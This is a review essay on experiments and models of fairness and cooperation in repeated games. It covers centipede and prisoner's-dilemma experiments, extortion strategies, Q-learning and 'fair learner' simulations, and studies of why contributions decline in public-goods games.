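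In *The prospect of a fair outcome triggers prosocial behaviour*, Saponara, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) show how much the end of a game can affect the way people play it. They used a centipede game, in which two players take turns deciding whether to stop or pass. A player who stops takes the larger share of a sum of money. If she passes, the sum grows and her partner decides. The game had six steps. If both players passed every time, they got nothing in one version and half the money each in the other. Two selfish players who reason backward from the end should stop at the first step in both versions.

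About 160 people played each version twice. In the version with nothing at the end, players most often stopped at the second or third step. The equal split made players an estimated 24 percentage points more likely to pass all the way to the end. With the equal split, the share of games that ended at the first step fell from 30% in the first game to 15% in the second.

Selfishness could also explain this, because the equal split is worth more money than nothing, which gives a selfish player who thinks her partner may keep passing more reason to pass as well. The last step is more informative, because the player there can take the larger share and her partner cannot respond in that game. In the version with the equal ending, only about 20% of players took the money at each step, so roughly four in five of those who reached the last step gave up the larger share for an equal one. They were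 not a random sample, since both players in these pairs had kept passing, and some may have been repaying their partner's trust.

People who didn't follow the selfish prediction scored as more prosocial in a separate task about dividing money. But when the game could end in an equal split, more of those who departed from the prediction had shown little concern for others in that task. Saponara and colleagues suggest that the fair ending works as a nudge, but the prospect of more money could have had the same effect.

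They also fitted a model in which players put some weight on their partner's earnings. The best-fitting weight was 0.1 in the version that ended with nothing and 0.4 in the other. Unless the two groups happened to differ a lot, this weight can't be a fixed trait.

### Taking advantage of a person

People who dislike being extorted are sometimes willing to extort others. D'Arcangelo and colleagues studied a game between trusters and partners in which partners could profit from occasional defection only if trusters saw the partners' whole record.

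If trusters see only the last move, extortion cannot be part of an equilibrium. If they kept cooperating after seeing a defection, their partner would do best to defect every time, and they would then do better to refuse. If they see his whole record, they can insist that he cooperate in, say, three rounds out of four. He then has no reason to cooperate less, and they still earn more than by refusing.

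The participants' behaviour fitted this reasoning closely. Partners with a visible record did better than mutual cooperation more often when they submitted a rule for a computer to play on their behalf (59%) than when they chose round by round (34%). When only the last move was visible, nobody did better than mutual cooperation with either method.

When trusters could see the record, 52% of partners submitted a rule to cooperate three-quarters of the time and 24% submitted a rule to cooperate always. When trusters saw only the last move, 19% chose three-quarters and 48% chose always. Many people were willing to take more than an equal share if they expected it to work. Others tried it where it could not work, so some of them had probably not understood the incentives.

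Being able to replace a partner also encouraged extortion in the experiment by Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski. Of the 29 players with this power, 13 became extortioners. They earned 27.1 cents per interaction, while their partners earned 16.1. In groups without an extortioner, both sides averaged 22.1 cents.

A player with this power had 120 interactions over the game, with two partners at a time, so an extra 5 cents in each was worth €6. This is only a rough estimate of what extortion was worth, since the players chose for themselves whether to extort. Yet 16 of the 29 did not extort, even though the vast majority of players in this position wrote afterwards that they had been aware of their advantage. Some may have held back out of fairness, and others may not have realised that extortion would pay. The 16 and their partners each cooperated in only about half of the rounds, so these players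 were not especially generous either.

### People and algorithms that only seek payoff

Another way to look for a fairness motive is to compare people with learners that cannot have one. *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compared human pairs with pairs of Q-learning algorithms in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A Q-learning algorithm keeps a running estimate of what each choice earns in each situation. It usually makes the choice with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another at random. It gives no weight to its partner's earnings.

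Kasberger and colleagues used three payoffs for mutual cooperation (32, 40 and 48) and four probabilities of another round, from 0.5 to 0.95. The other payoffs were 50, 25 and 12. People cooperated more than the algorithms in all twelve combinations, and the difference was statistically significant in eight.

In one of those combinations, cooperation is not worthwhile for selfish players. With a payoff of 32, the chance of another round would have to be at least (50 − 32)/(50 − 25) = 0.72, but it was 0.5. The algorithms never cooperated under conditions like these, while people sometimes did. This resembles Dreber and colleagues' finding that generosity mattered only where cooperation wasn't worthwhile for selfish players.

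But the gap between people and algorithms does not measure fairness, because people can think ahead and persuade themselves to take a risk, while these algorithms learn only from past outcomes. The comparison also depends on how the researchers set up the algorithms. When Kasberger and colleagues made them choose at random more often, the algorithms cooperated more than people did if the reward for cooperation and the chance of another round were both very high.

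Dal Bó and Fréchette found in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* that where cooperation can't be an equilibrium, it falls to low levels as people play more games. Some of the early cooperation may have been a mistake that people learned to avoid. Fair-minded people may also have given up after meeting too many defectors.

The algorithms also sustained cooperation differently from people. Both used tit for tat, but people also used Grim, which never forgives a defection and which the algorithms almost never used when they always played the same partner. Some of the algorithms learned to cooperate only after both players had defected, so two of them together alternated between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. When the algorithms changed partners within larger groups, that rule disappeared and Grim became common. Since a learner with no feelings about its partner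 can arrive at Grim, a person who uses it isn't necessarily acting out of resentment.

### When cooperation pays two people unequally

Perhaps fairness matters only when it conflicts with profit, which would reconcile these results with people's refusal to be extorted. In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is both profitable and equal, so knowing how fair-minded people are doesn't help much in predicting who will cooperate. With an extortionate program, cooperation is profitable but unequal, so fair-mindedness could affect whether people cooperate.

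Bland, Bochet and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperation Under the Shadow of Inequality*, tested this idea between people. In their main game, mutual cooperation paid one player 9 and the other 6. In two comparison games it paid both players 9 or both players 6. Mutual defection always paid 3 each, and defecting on a cooperator paid 10 and left the cooperator with nothing. The 770 participants played ten repeated games each, with changing partners. In most versions they kept the same role throughout, but in one they swapped the better-paid role every round. The table gives the share who opened with cooperation:

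| Payoffs from mutual cooperation | 10% chance of another round | 80% chance of another round |
|---|---|---|
| 9 each | 40% | 70% |
| 9 and 6, swapping roles each round | not tested | 50% |
| 9 and 6, fixed roles | 12% | 32% |
| 6 each | 11% | 34% |

The most important comparison is between the last two rows. In one game, both players earn 6 from mutual cooperation, while in the game with unequal payoffs, the lower-paid player still earns 6 but is 3 behind the other player. By Fehr and Schmidt's formula, mutual cooperation is then worth 6 − 3α to her. If α is above 1, that is less than the 3 she gets from mutual defection. Bland and colleagues measured α with an ultimatum game and found a median of 1.5. More than half of the lower-paid players should therefore have preferred mutual defection, yet cooperation was about the same as when both players earned 6.

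The test does not rule out a moderate effect. At an 80% chance of another round, a rough 95% interval for the effect of inequality runs from 15 points less cooperation to 13 points more. Even an effect at either end of that interval would be much smaller than the 41-point gap between the strong extortionate and generous programs.

The amount of inequality doesn't explain why people reacted so differently. The lower-paid player in Bland and colleagues' game falls 1 unit behind the other player for each unit she gains by cooperating. Someone facing the strong extortionate program falls 2 units behind, and someone facing the mild one falls half a unit behind. If people disliked inequality itself, their reaction to Bland and colleagues' game should have been between their reactions to the two programs.

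The games differ in who seems responsible for the inequality. In Bland and colleagues' game, the experimenters had set the unequal payoffs, and a better-paid player who cooperated was doing all she could for her partner. An extortionate program gets its advantage by defecting on someone who has just cooperated, and a student who thinks she is playing another student will probably take that as a choice to exploit her. Bland and colleagues suggest that α, as measured in an ultimatum game, partly reflects reciprocity, and players have nothing to reciprocate when none of them chose the inequality.

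People with a higher β, who mind being ahead more, were more likely to cooperate in the first round, whether or not the payoffs were equal. When there was a 10% chance of another round, a person with β = 0.5 was about 8 percentage points more likely to cooperate than a person with β = 0. The evidence for such an effect was weaker when the chance was 80%. Raising the payoff for mutual cooperation from 6 each to 9 each had a larger effect, increasing cooperation by 29 to 36 percentage points.

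The idea that fairness shows only when profit and equality conflict therefore needs narrowing. People seem to accept earning less than a partner when the rules of the game cause it, but to resist when they think the partner chose it. Even then, they may give in if resisting would reduce their earnings too much, as Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski's players did when their partner could replace them. Bland and colleagues propose testing the role of responsibility directly by letting the better-paid player decide whether the payoffs are equal or unequal. If people refuse to be extorted because of reciprocity, lower-paid players should cooperate less with a partner who chose the unequal payoffs than with one who had no choice.

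## Can caring about fairness pay off in the long run?

Someone who aims for equal shares gives up money when she refuses a profitable but unequal deal. She may still end up richer than someone who aims for money, because her concern for fairness can lead her partners to treat her better. A fairness motive can therefore survive even if people copy the highest earners, or if the highest earners have the most children.

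Economists have studied this question with models in which people's preferences guide their choices, and the resulting payoffs determine which preferences spread. McAvoy and colleagues review this work and describe two ways social preferences can last. A partner has a reason to treat a player well if he can see that she will act on her sense of fairness even when doing so lowers her payoff. Fair-minded people can also do well if they mostly meet each other. In McAvoy and colleagues' own model, players cannot see each other's motives and meet at random, but fairness can still raise a player's payoff because her partner is learning too.

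### Two ways of learning

The simulated players face a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which a player who cooperates loses 1 and gives the partner 2. Each player gains 1 if both cooperate and nothing if both defect, while a lone cooperator loses 1 and the partner gains 2. Each player starts with a random memory-one strategy. At each learning step, one player considers a new strategy, with each cooperation probability changed by at most 0.1, and compares what the old and new strategies would earn over a long game if the partner's strategy stayed the same.

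A selfish learner keeps the new strategy only if its own payoff rises. McAvoy and colleagues call the alternative "fairness-mediated team learning", and a player who uses it can be called a fair learner. With probability ω, a fair learner keeps the new strategy only if it raises the two players' total payoff. Otherwise it keeps the new strategy only if it narrows the gap between them. The probability is

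ω = exp(−d²/2σ²)

where d is the current difference in payoffs and σ sets how much inequality the learner tolerates.

In this game, both aims depend only on how often each player cooperates. If one player cooperates in a share x of rounds and the other in a share y, the first earns 2y − x and the second earns 2x − y. Their total payoff is x + y, and the gap between their payoffs is three times the difference between x and y. So a fair learner tries to get more cooperation from either player while keeping the two rates close. McAvoy and colleagues set σ at 0.1 for this game, which makes the learner quite strict about fairness. When both players cooperate equally often, it considers only the total. When one cooperates five percentage points more often than the other, it considers the total about a third of the time, and at ten points only 1% of the time.

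### How one fair learner changes the result

When both players were selfish learners, about 6% of 100,000 runs ended in mutual cooperation and almost all the rest in mutual defection. When one of the two was a fair learner, more than 99% ended in mutual cooperation. When both players began by always defecting, two selfish learners never moved away from mutual defection, while pairs with a fair learner reliably did.

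To see how they escape, suppose both players always defect. Their payoffs are equal, so the fair learner considers only the total, and it accepts a strategy that sometimes cooperates. Each time it cooperates, it loses 1 and its partner gains 2. A selfish learner would reject this change. As the gap between their payoffs widens, the fair learner starts to accept changes that narrow it, and cooperates less often. Meanwhile, its response to cooperation also changes, because each new strategy alters several probabilities at once.

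Suppose the fair learner has come to cooperate with probability p after its partner cooperates and q after its partner defects. By cooperating, the partner gives up 1 and raises the chance of receiving 2 in the next round by p − q. Even a selfish partner therefore gains by cooperating more if 2(p − q) > 1, or p − q > 1/2. The fair learner loses a little at first, but both players end up better off.

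The fair learner needs both of its aims, equality and a high total payoff. With equality as its only aim, mutual defection is good enough because both players get nothing, and its games often end with a lot of defection. If it aims only for a high total, it tends to cooperate whatever happens, and a selfish partner exploits it.

McAvoy and colleagues also tried a learner that switches between narrowing the gap and raising its own payoff. It did about as badly against a selfish learner as another selfish learner would. Of the rules they tried, this one is the closest to Fehr and Schmidt's inequity aversion, though the resemblance is loose because Fehr and Schmidt add the two concerns together instead of switching between them. The rule that succeeds in the model instead combines a concern for the joint result with fairness as protection against exploitation.

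### When earnings decide which rule spreads

In these simulations, a fair learner never ends up with a higher payoff than a selfish partner, and at first it usually gets less. It can still spread through a population, because spreading depends on each kind of learner's average payoff across everyone it meets. In the long run, two selfish learners average only about 0.06 each in this game, since just 6% of pairs reach the payoff of 1. A fair learner gets close to 1 with either kind of partner.

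McAvoy and colleagues model the spread with the replicator equation, a standard formula in which the share of a type grows when it earns more than the population's average. The result depends on how many learning steps the players have before their earnings count:

- With fewer than about 20 steps, selfish learning wins. Fair learners do better among themselves than selfish learners do, but a selfish learner does better still by exploiting them.
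- Between about 20 and 60 steps, whichever rule is common enough at the start takes over.
- After about 60 steps, fair learning spreads even from a very small start. In the long run it takes over from one player in a thousand.

The simulated games last 1,000 rounds on average, so 60 learning steps would take about 60,000 rounds if players had to play a whole game before each change. The "long run" in this model is far longer than any of the experiments with students.

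The benefit of fair learning also depends on the game. The table shows the share of runs that reached about the highest possible total payoff, and the share in which two selfish learners got about equal payoffs. With one fair learner, payoffs were about equal in over 99% of runs in every game.

| Game (T, R, P, S) | Highest total: two selfish learners | Highest total: one fair learner | Equal payoffs: two selfish learners |
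|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma above (2, 1, 0, −1) | 6% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Prisoner's dilemma where taking turns is best (9, 3, 0, −1) | 5% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Prisoner's dilemma where taking turns is worst (5, 4, 3, 0) | 3% | 20% | over 99% |
| Snowdrift game where mutual cooperation is best (4, 3, −1, 0) | 25% | 98% | 27% |
| Snowdrift game where taking turns is best (9, 3, −1, 0) | over 99% | over 99% | 22% |
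| Hero game (2, 1, 0, 3) | over 99% | over 99% | 32% |

In the third game, a player who cooperates alone lowers the total payoff from 6 to 5. A fair learner facing constant defection therefore has no reason to try cooperating, and both players keep defecting.

In a snowdrift game, a player does better by cooperating alone than when both defect, and in the hero game both players do best by choosing differently. Two selfish learners in these games nearly always find the highest total payoff, but often one of them gets the larger share every time. A fair learner gets the players to take turns, which equalises their payoffs without raising the average. Evolution in this model depends only on average payoffs, so fairness gains no advantage in these games and selfish learning can persist. Fairness spreads in the model when it helps players reach a larger total.

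A coercive learner can earn more than a fair one against a selfish learner. McAvoy and colleagues describe a coercive learner that tries to raise the total payoff only while it is earning at least twice as much as its partner. Against a selfish learner in the first game, it averaged 1.18 and its partner 0.59, whereas a fair learner gets about 1. They did not study how this rule fares in a population. Two coercive learners would obstruct each other, though, because they cannot both earn at least twice as much as the other unless both payoffs are zero or negative.

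### How well the model fits people

To compare the model with the German students who had refused to cooperate with extortionate programs, McAvoy and colleagues had a single simulated learner face either the strong extortionate or the strong generous program. The learner began by cooperating 35% of the time, regardless of what had happened in earlier rounds, and had 100 chances to change its strategy. On average over 1,000 runs, selfish learners came to cooperate with both programs, while fair learners cooperated fully only with the generous one, which is closer to what the students did.

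This matches only the broad pattern, and other rules might match it too. For example, the simulations did not include a learner that responds to its partner's behaviour without comparing earnings. The comparison also shows that fairness does not pay off when the partner cannot change. A fair learner gains in the long run by changing how its partner behaves, but the programs in the experiment were fixed, so the students who refused lost money. They may have been using an approach that works with people who adapt.

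The simulated learners compare exact payoffs and can detect an improvement as small as a trillionth of a unit, which people cannot do. McAvoy and colleagues reply that a learner only needs to know whether a change helps, not by how much, but even that was hard to judge in the 60-round games.

For most games, McAvoy and colleagues also tuned σ in the fair learner's favour, trying 100 values and keeping the one that earned it the most against a selfish learner. The values they kept ranged from 0.01 to 1. They report broadly similar results with σ fixed at 0.25, so the tuning probably improves the figures more than it creates the effect. They also limit their claims to pairs, where each player has more influence over the other than in a larger group.

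The 6% figure is specific to this selfish learner, which makes small changes and never accepts a loss. Selfish players who learn in other ways can sometimes reach fair outcomes. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes simulated ultimatum games in which players who learned from their own rewards reached fair splits without outside help such as reputation. They were generally fairer when they gave more weight to past experience and future rewards. According to *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, researchers still disagree about when individual learners come to cooperate without intending to.

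### Standing firm against an extortioner

Press and Dyson assumed that the extortioner's strategy is fixed and that the partner adapts to it. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, instead fix the partner's strategy and let the extortioner adapt. They look for strategies, which they call unbending, that make an extortioner earn less the more he demands. An extortioner who cares about his own earnings then does best with an equal split.

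The strong generous program from the experiments turns out to be one of these strategies. It fixes one straight line between the two players' payoffs and the extortioner fixes another, so their earnings must lie where the lines cross. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 and an extortion factor of χ, Chen and Fu's formula gives the extortioner

1 + 4χ/(3χ − 1)

which falls as χ rises. Against a partner who always cooperates, his earnings rise instead:

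| Extortion factor | Extortioner's earnings from constant cooperation | Extortioner's earnings from the strong generous strategy | Generous player's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal split) | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 1.5 | 3.31 | 2.71 | 2.14 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 2.50 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 4.13 | 2.38 | 1.14 |

Resisting an extortioner lowers a player's payoff at first but can raise it over the whole game. At an extortion factor of 3, the generous player earns 1.50 a round while she resists and 3 a round if the extortioner gives in, compared with 1.91 if she always cooperates. Assuming he gives in all at once, she earns more overall by resisting as long as he does so before about 73% of the game is over. If he never gives in, she earns 0.41 a round less than she would have by always cooperating.

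Chen and Fu find a similar advantage in populations. One unbending strategy, which researchers had found by computer search, earns 1.5 against an extortioner with a factor of 2, who earns 2. But two unbending players earn 3 each when they meet, while two extortioners earn 1 each. They calculate that selection favours the unbending strategy in any population of three or more.

They acknowledge that resisting extortion is difficult in practice. A player may not be able to tell that her partner is extorting her, and she may give up too soon, as people did when their partner stood to win a bonus or could replace them. The extortioner also has to be willing to learn. A payoff maximiser holding out for better terms could use an unbending strategy too.

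### When longer games make fairness harder

A longer game makes cooperation easier to sustain in the prisoner's dilemma, but Mandal, Patra and Chakraborty (2026), in *Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game*, find that it can make fair offers harder to sustain. In each round of their model, one player offers the other either half of a sum or a small share, and the other simultaneously demands either half or the small share. Both get nothing if the offer is below the demand.

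Some players in the model always choose half and some always choose the small share. Others, called compliers, begin with half and then copy their partner's last choice. When two compliers meet, they split the sum equally in every round. When an offerer who always chooses the small share meets a complying accepter, the offerer gets nothing in the first round because the accepter demands half. After that, the accepter lowers the demand to match the offer, and the offerer keeps nearly everything.

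If the small share is 5%, he averages 0.95δ a round (δ is again the chance of another round), while a complying offerer averages 0.5. He therefore earns more by being unfair when δ is above 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53, which corresponds to an average game length of just over two rounds. In shorter games, the loss in the first round is enough to deter him.

In longer games, only a firm accepter, who demands half every time, deters an unfair offerer. A population of complying offerers and firm accepters can keep out players who are unfair in both roles, however long the game. But accepters who copy the last offer can still enter. They earn exactly as much as firm accepters while offers are fair, and more when offers are unfair, because they accept a small share where firm accepters get nothing. Once they are common, unfair offers become profitable again. In Mandal and colleagues' simulations of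 populations that started out entirely unfair, fairness was more common at δ = 0.3 than at δ = 0.9.

The result depends partly on the players choosing simultaneously. In an ordinary ultimatum game, a complying accepter could react to an offer in the same round. The model also defines firmness only by behaviour, so it can come from greed as well as fairness. Mandal and colleagues cite an experiment with repeated ultimatum games in which accepters rejected many fair offers to build a tough reputation and get a larger share.

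## Why do contributions fall in repeated group games?

McAvoy and colleagues' results on fair learners apply only to pairs. In larger groups, cooperation usually declines over repeated rounds. Burton-Chellew and West (2021), in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, collected 237 repeated public-goods games from 129 studies with 17,940 participants. None of the games let players talk to, reward or punish each other. On average, players contributed 49% of their money in the first round, and contributions then fell by 2.4 percentage points a round.

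### Disappointment or learning

One explanation is that most people are fair-minded. They contribute because they expect others to, then find that others contribute less than they had hoped. They don't want to earn less than the free riders, so they cut their own contributions, which disappoints the remaining contributors in turn.

The other explanation is that most people want to earn as much as they can but don't understand at first that contributing costs them money. With an MPCR of 0.4, for instance, a player loses 0.6 units for each unit she contributes. If she learns this from her own results, her contributions will fall whatever she thinks of the other members.

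People learn something under both explanations, either about each other or about the payoffs. Both explanations also predict that a player's contributions will tend to follow those of her group. A fair-minded player follows the others on purpose, while a selfish learner may do so by accident. If she contributes more in a round when the others do too, her payoff goes up, and she may wrongly conclude that her own contribution raised it. So evidence of conditional cooperation is not enough to choose between the explanations.

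### How much of a player's payoff is her own doing

Burton-Chellew and West look for a difference in how fast contributions should fall. A player can learn from her payoffs only if she can see how her own choice affected them, and the other members' choices can hide that effect.

Suppose each player has 20 coins and the MPCR is 0.4. A player who contributes everything loses 12 coins compared with contributing nothing. In a group of three, the two other members can add between 0 and 16 coins to her payoff. In a group of twelve, the eleven others can add up to 88. Burton-Chellew and West define a player's influence as the part of this possible variation that she controls:

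influence = (1 − MPCR) / ((1 − MPCR) + MPCR × (N − 1))

where N is the number of players and the MPCR is below 1. For the group of three, this is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.8), or 43%. For the group of twelve, it is 0.6/(0.6 + 4.4), or 12%. Raising the MPCR also lowers influence, because contributing then costs less and the other members' contributions are worth more:

| Group size | MPCR | Cost of contributing 20 coins | Most the others can add | Influence |
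|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.4 | 12 | 16 | 43% |
| 12 | 0.4 | 12 | 88 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.8 | 4 | 32 | 11% |

If a player in the group of twelve contributes all 20 coins in one round and nothing in the next, the change alone raises her payoff by 12 coins. But if the others happen to contribute 3 coins less each, their lower contributions reduce what she receives from the fund by 13.2 coins, so her payoff falls even though she made the more profitable choice. In the group of three, the other two would each have to contribute over 15 coins less for her payoff to fall.

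If all the players choose at random from the same range, the correlation between a player's contributions and her payoffs is

−(1 − MPCR) / √((1 − MPCR)² + MPCR² × (N − 1))

This gives −0.73 for the first group in the table, −0.41 for the second and −0.17 for the third. The influence measure is therefore only a rough guide, since by that measure the last two groups are almost equally hard to learn in. Burton-Chellew and West estimated similar correlations by simulation for each combination of group size and MPCR. These correlations predicted how fast contributions fell in real games better than influence did.

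### Playing without knowing that it is a game

To see how fast people learn from payoffs alone, Burton-Chellew and West had 216 people in Oxford play public-goods games without knowing it. In each of 16 rounds, each participant had 20 virtual coins and chose how many to put into a "black box". The researchers told participants the box would turn their input into an output using a fixed formula and an element of chance, but the "chance" was other participants' contributions.

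Fairness could hardly affect these choices, because participants did not know that anyone else was involved. When the researchers asked afterwards what the experiment was about, at most five people mentioned anything social. Over half wrote that it was about risk, gambling or investing.

In the groups of three with an MPCR of 0.4, contributions fell from 46% to 15% over the 16 rounds. In both low-influence versions, contributions ended at just over 50%, so people apparently learned nothing on average.

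Participants do eventually learn to contribute less. In *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games*, Burton-Chellew and West (2022) replaced the hidden people with computer players that chose at random. In the two low-influence versions, participants were still contributing 9.4 and 9.7 of their 20 coins after 16 rounds, but 6.2 and 5.4 after 40 rounds. They learned at about the same speed whether the hidden players were people or computers.

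Burton-Chellew and West also describe an earlier experiment that compared a black box with an ordinary public-goods game. In both, contributions started at around 40 to 50% and fell to about 15% by round 16. The similarity is striking because only players in the ordinary game could be disappointed in other players. But the two declines could have different causes, since people in the ordinary game had read how the payoffs worked. The black box shows that trial and error can produce a decline of the usual size, but not that people who know the rules rely on it.

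### Comparing the 237 games

Across the published games, contributions fell faster when players had more influence over their own payoffs. The decline was faster in smaller groups and in games with a lower marginal per capita return (MPCR), even after Burton-Chellew and West controlled for whether groups stayed together and what players saw after each round.

They also tried to explain the differences through fairness. In some of their models, contributors react to differences in contributions or earnings. In others, contributors are more patient with free riders when contributing does more good. None of these models fitted the data as well as the learning model.

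The fairness models rest on the questionable assumption that the share of conditional cooperators is the same whatever the group size and MPCR. In Fehr and Schmidt's model of inequity aversion, that share should depend on the MPCR. If everyone else contributes fully, a player who keeps back one unit gains 1 − MPCR and gets one unit ahead of all the others, so she contributes only if her β (how much she minds being ahead) is above 1 − MPCR. β has to be above 0.6 when the MPCR is 0.4, but only above 0.2 when the MPCR is 0.8, so more people should be willing to cooperate at the higher MPCR, and contributions may hold up better for that reason. But the threshold doesn't depend on group size, so it doesn't explain why contributions fell more slowly in larger groups.

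Influence mattered less in games where players could see what the other members earned. Learning can explain this, because the members who contribute least always earn the most in that round, and players can see this in a group of any size. Burton-Chellew and West argue that fair-minded players who understood the game wouldn't need to see these earnings, because they could work them out from the contributions. They may expect too much of players, who can know that free riders earn more and still resent it more when the amounts are on the screen.

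Behaviour in games with an MPCR above 1 is harder to explain by fairness. In these games, contributing everything is best for both the player and the group, so selfish and generous players should both do it from the start. In ten such games with 255 participants, people initially contributed 66% on average. Contributions then rose, which was the profitable direction, and they rose faster where players had more influence. Spite could explain why people held back at first, but it doesn't easily explain why influence should matter.

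All of these comparisons use averages, which can hide very different behaviour. A fall of 2.4 points a round could mean that every player contributes slightly less each time, or that about one player in forty goes from contributing everything to contributing nothing. When groups diverge, an average across them may also describe none of them. *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (2025) reports public-goods experiments in 134 Honduran villages in which some groups settled into lasting high cooperation and others into lasting low cooperation.

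Motives are even harder to infer from averages. Influence is calculated from group size and MPCR, so anything else that depends on those two could produce the same pattern. The original researchers also chose group sizes and MPCRs for their own reasons, so the games may differ in other ways. Burton-Chellew and West acknowledge that they had no data on individuals.

In *Payoff-based learning explains the decline in cooperation in public goods games*, Burton-Chellew, Nax and West (2015) used individual choices to compare several rules that players might be following. A learning rule aimed at raising the player's own income fitted best. People responded to what others contributed, but this conditional cooperation disappeared when the experimenters made the consequences of contributing clearer by also showing what the others earned. If people understood the game and wanted equal outcomes, that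 extra information should not have stopped them from matching each other's contributions.

### Separating payoffs from other people's choices

In most experiments, players see both their own earnings and the contributions of others after each round, so they can learn from their payoffs and be disappointed by their group at the same time. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, separated the two. They had 616 people in Lausanne play nine rounds in fixed groups of four, with an MPCR of 0.4, and varied what the groups saw:

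| Feedback after each round | Groups | Fall in contributions per round (percentage points) | Groups with a significant decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 1.0 | 24% |
| Others' contributions only | 53 | 1.9 | 36% |
| Own payoff only | 40 | 3.6 | 70% |
| Both | 40 | 3.4 | 65% |

Contributions fell 1.7 points a round faster when players saw only their payoffs than when they saw only what others had contributed. The 95% interval for this difference runs from 0.6 to 2.7 points.

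The comparison between the second and fourth rows is more informative. A player who knows what the others contributed can work out her own payoff. If she puts in 5 of her 20 units and the other three average 10, the fund holds 35 units, she receives 14 of them, and she ends with 29. If she understands the game, she learns nothing new from being shown the 29. Yet contributions fell 1.5 points a round faster when players saw their payoffs as well. Disappointment with other members alone doesn't explain this, since players in both versions knew what the others contributed.

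But learning from payoffs can't explain the whole decline. Contributions fell from 47% to 29% among people who saw only what others had contributed, about half as fast as among those who saw their payoffs. They even fell a little among people who saw nothing. Those players could neither learn from results nor react to free riders, so they may have understood the game better after thinking about it longer.

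Burton-Chellew and Guérin describe the effect of seeing others' contributions as negligible, which is too strong. They estimate that this feedback sped up the decline by 0.9 points a round compared with no feedback. That difference could be due to chance, but the 95% interval extends to 2.2 points, more than the estimated difference between payoff feedback and feedback on others' choices. With only 21 groups in the version without feedback, the experiment can't rule out a sizeable effect of disappointment.

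After the game, the researchers asked whether a player who wants to earn as much as possible in a single round should consider what others contribute. The correct answer is no, because each contributed unit costs her 0.6 whatever the others do. Only 25% of participants got this right, and 53% answered yes. A player with that mistaken belief might match others' contributions for purely selfish reasons.

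The researchers also asked 568 of the participants what had motivated them. Of these, 54% said they had wanted to make as much money as possible, and 6% had wanted to make more than others. The other 40% described a social motive, with 28% wanting to avoid unequal outcomes and 12% wanting to help the group even at their own expense. People may be reluctant to admit to selfishness, so the true share of selfish players could be higher. But someone who began with good intentions and then gave up on her group might also have picked the selfish answer.

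### Why fair-minded groups can still fail

Fischbacher and Gächter (2009) make the most detailed case for the fairness explanation in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*. They argue that cooperation would decline even if a group had no free riders, because most conditional cooperators contribute somewhat less than they expect others to.

In the experiment, 140 students in Zurich did two tasks. In one, they filled in a table like the one Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr used in 2001, stating how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others. In the other, they played ten rounds with an MPCR of 0.4 in groups that changed every round, and were paid for guessing what the others would contribute. Half the students filled in the table first, and the rest played the ten rounds first.

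In the tables, 55% of the students were conditional cooperators and 23% never contributed anything. On average, a student's stated contribution was 0.956 tokens plus 0.425 for each token in the others' average contribution. If the others averaged 10 out of 20 tokens, she would contribute about 5.2.

Students contributed more in the actual rounds than in their tables, but still less than they expected from others. Fischbacher and Gächter estimate that

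contribution = 0.242 × amount in the table + 0.666 × expected contribution − 0.473

Students also adjusted their expectations only gradually. The estimate for each new round is

new expectation = 0.415 × others' last contribution + 0.569 × old expectation + 0.118

Putting the average table into these equations shows how contributions decline. A student who expects 8 tokens from the others contributes about 5.9. If everyone does this, each student sees that the others contributed 5.9 and lowers her expectation to 7.1, so in the next round she contributes about 5.2. Expectations keep falling by about 11% a round, and by the tenth round contributions have fallen to about 2 tokens. Contributions in the real groups started higher, at 8 tokens, and fell by about 0.64 a round, also reaching about 2.

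Fischbacher and Gächter ran fuller simulations with each student's own table, and the simulated decline closely followed the real one. When they replaced these tables with perfect matching, contributions hardly fell. Replacing the individual tables with an average one made surprisingly little difference until the last few rounds. So contributions could fall most of the way to zero even in a group of identical, moderately fair-minded people.

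This argument is strong because the researchers could predict the course of the decline from preferences they had measured separately. The experiment also provides evidence against the claim that players were confused. All the students had to answer ten questions about the payoffs correctly before they could start, and those who filled in the table after ten rounds gave much the same answers as those who did it first. If playing had taught students that contributing was a mistake, more of those who filled in the table afterwards should have entered only zeros.

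Other attempts to remove confusion haven't clearly reduced contributions either. When experimenters in Munich told players that contributing nothing would earn them the most, and explained why, contributions averaged 7.5 tokens out of 20, compared with 9.1 for players who got the usual instructions. The difference wasn't significant, although with only 93 players the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit (2017) report in *On the long-run efficacy of punishments and recommendations* that a simple appeal to goodwill led to high cooperation over many rounds, without any punishment for free riders. The appeal didn't change the payoffs, so players who were only learning from their payoffs should still have reduced their contributions.

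The weak point in Fischbacher and Gächter's argument is that they don't establish why people fill in the tables as they do. Their simulations take as given that people contribute more when others do, and work out what follows. A student who thinks matching others is the best way to make money could produce the same table as one who thinks it is fair, and the simulated decline would be identical. Passing a quiz on the payoffs doesn't rule out the first motive, since people can calculate an example correctly without noticing that contributing always costs them money.

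### Conditional cooperators who stop cooperating

If the tables record a lasting preference for fairness, they should stay the same as expectations change. Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral tested this in *The stability of conditional cooperation* (2020) by asking players for the equivalent of the table in every round.

In one experiment, 134 people in Trento played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with three levels of cooperation, each time with a randomly chosen partner. One player moved first and the other responded. Before learning their roles, all participants stated how they would respond to each possible first move.

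About two-thirds of the participants began as conditional cooperators of some kind. Of the 54 people who began by matching the first player's choice exactly, only 16 (30%) still mostly did so in the last five rounds. Of those who began by always defecting, 77% still mostly did so. Many of the cooperators became unconditional defectors, and almost nobody changed the other way.

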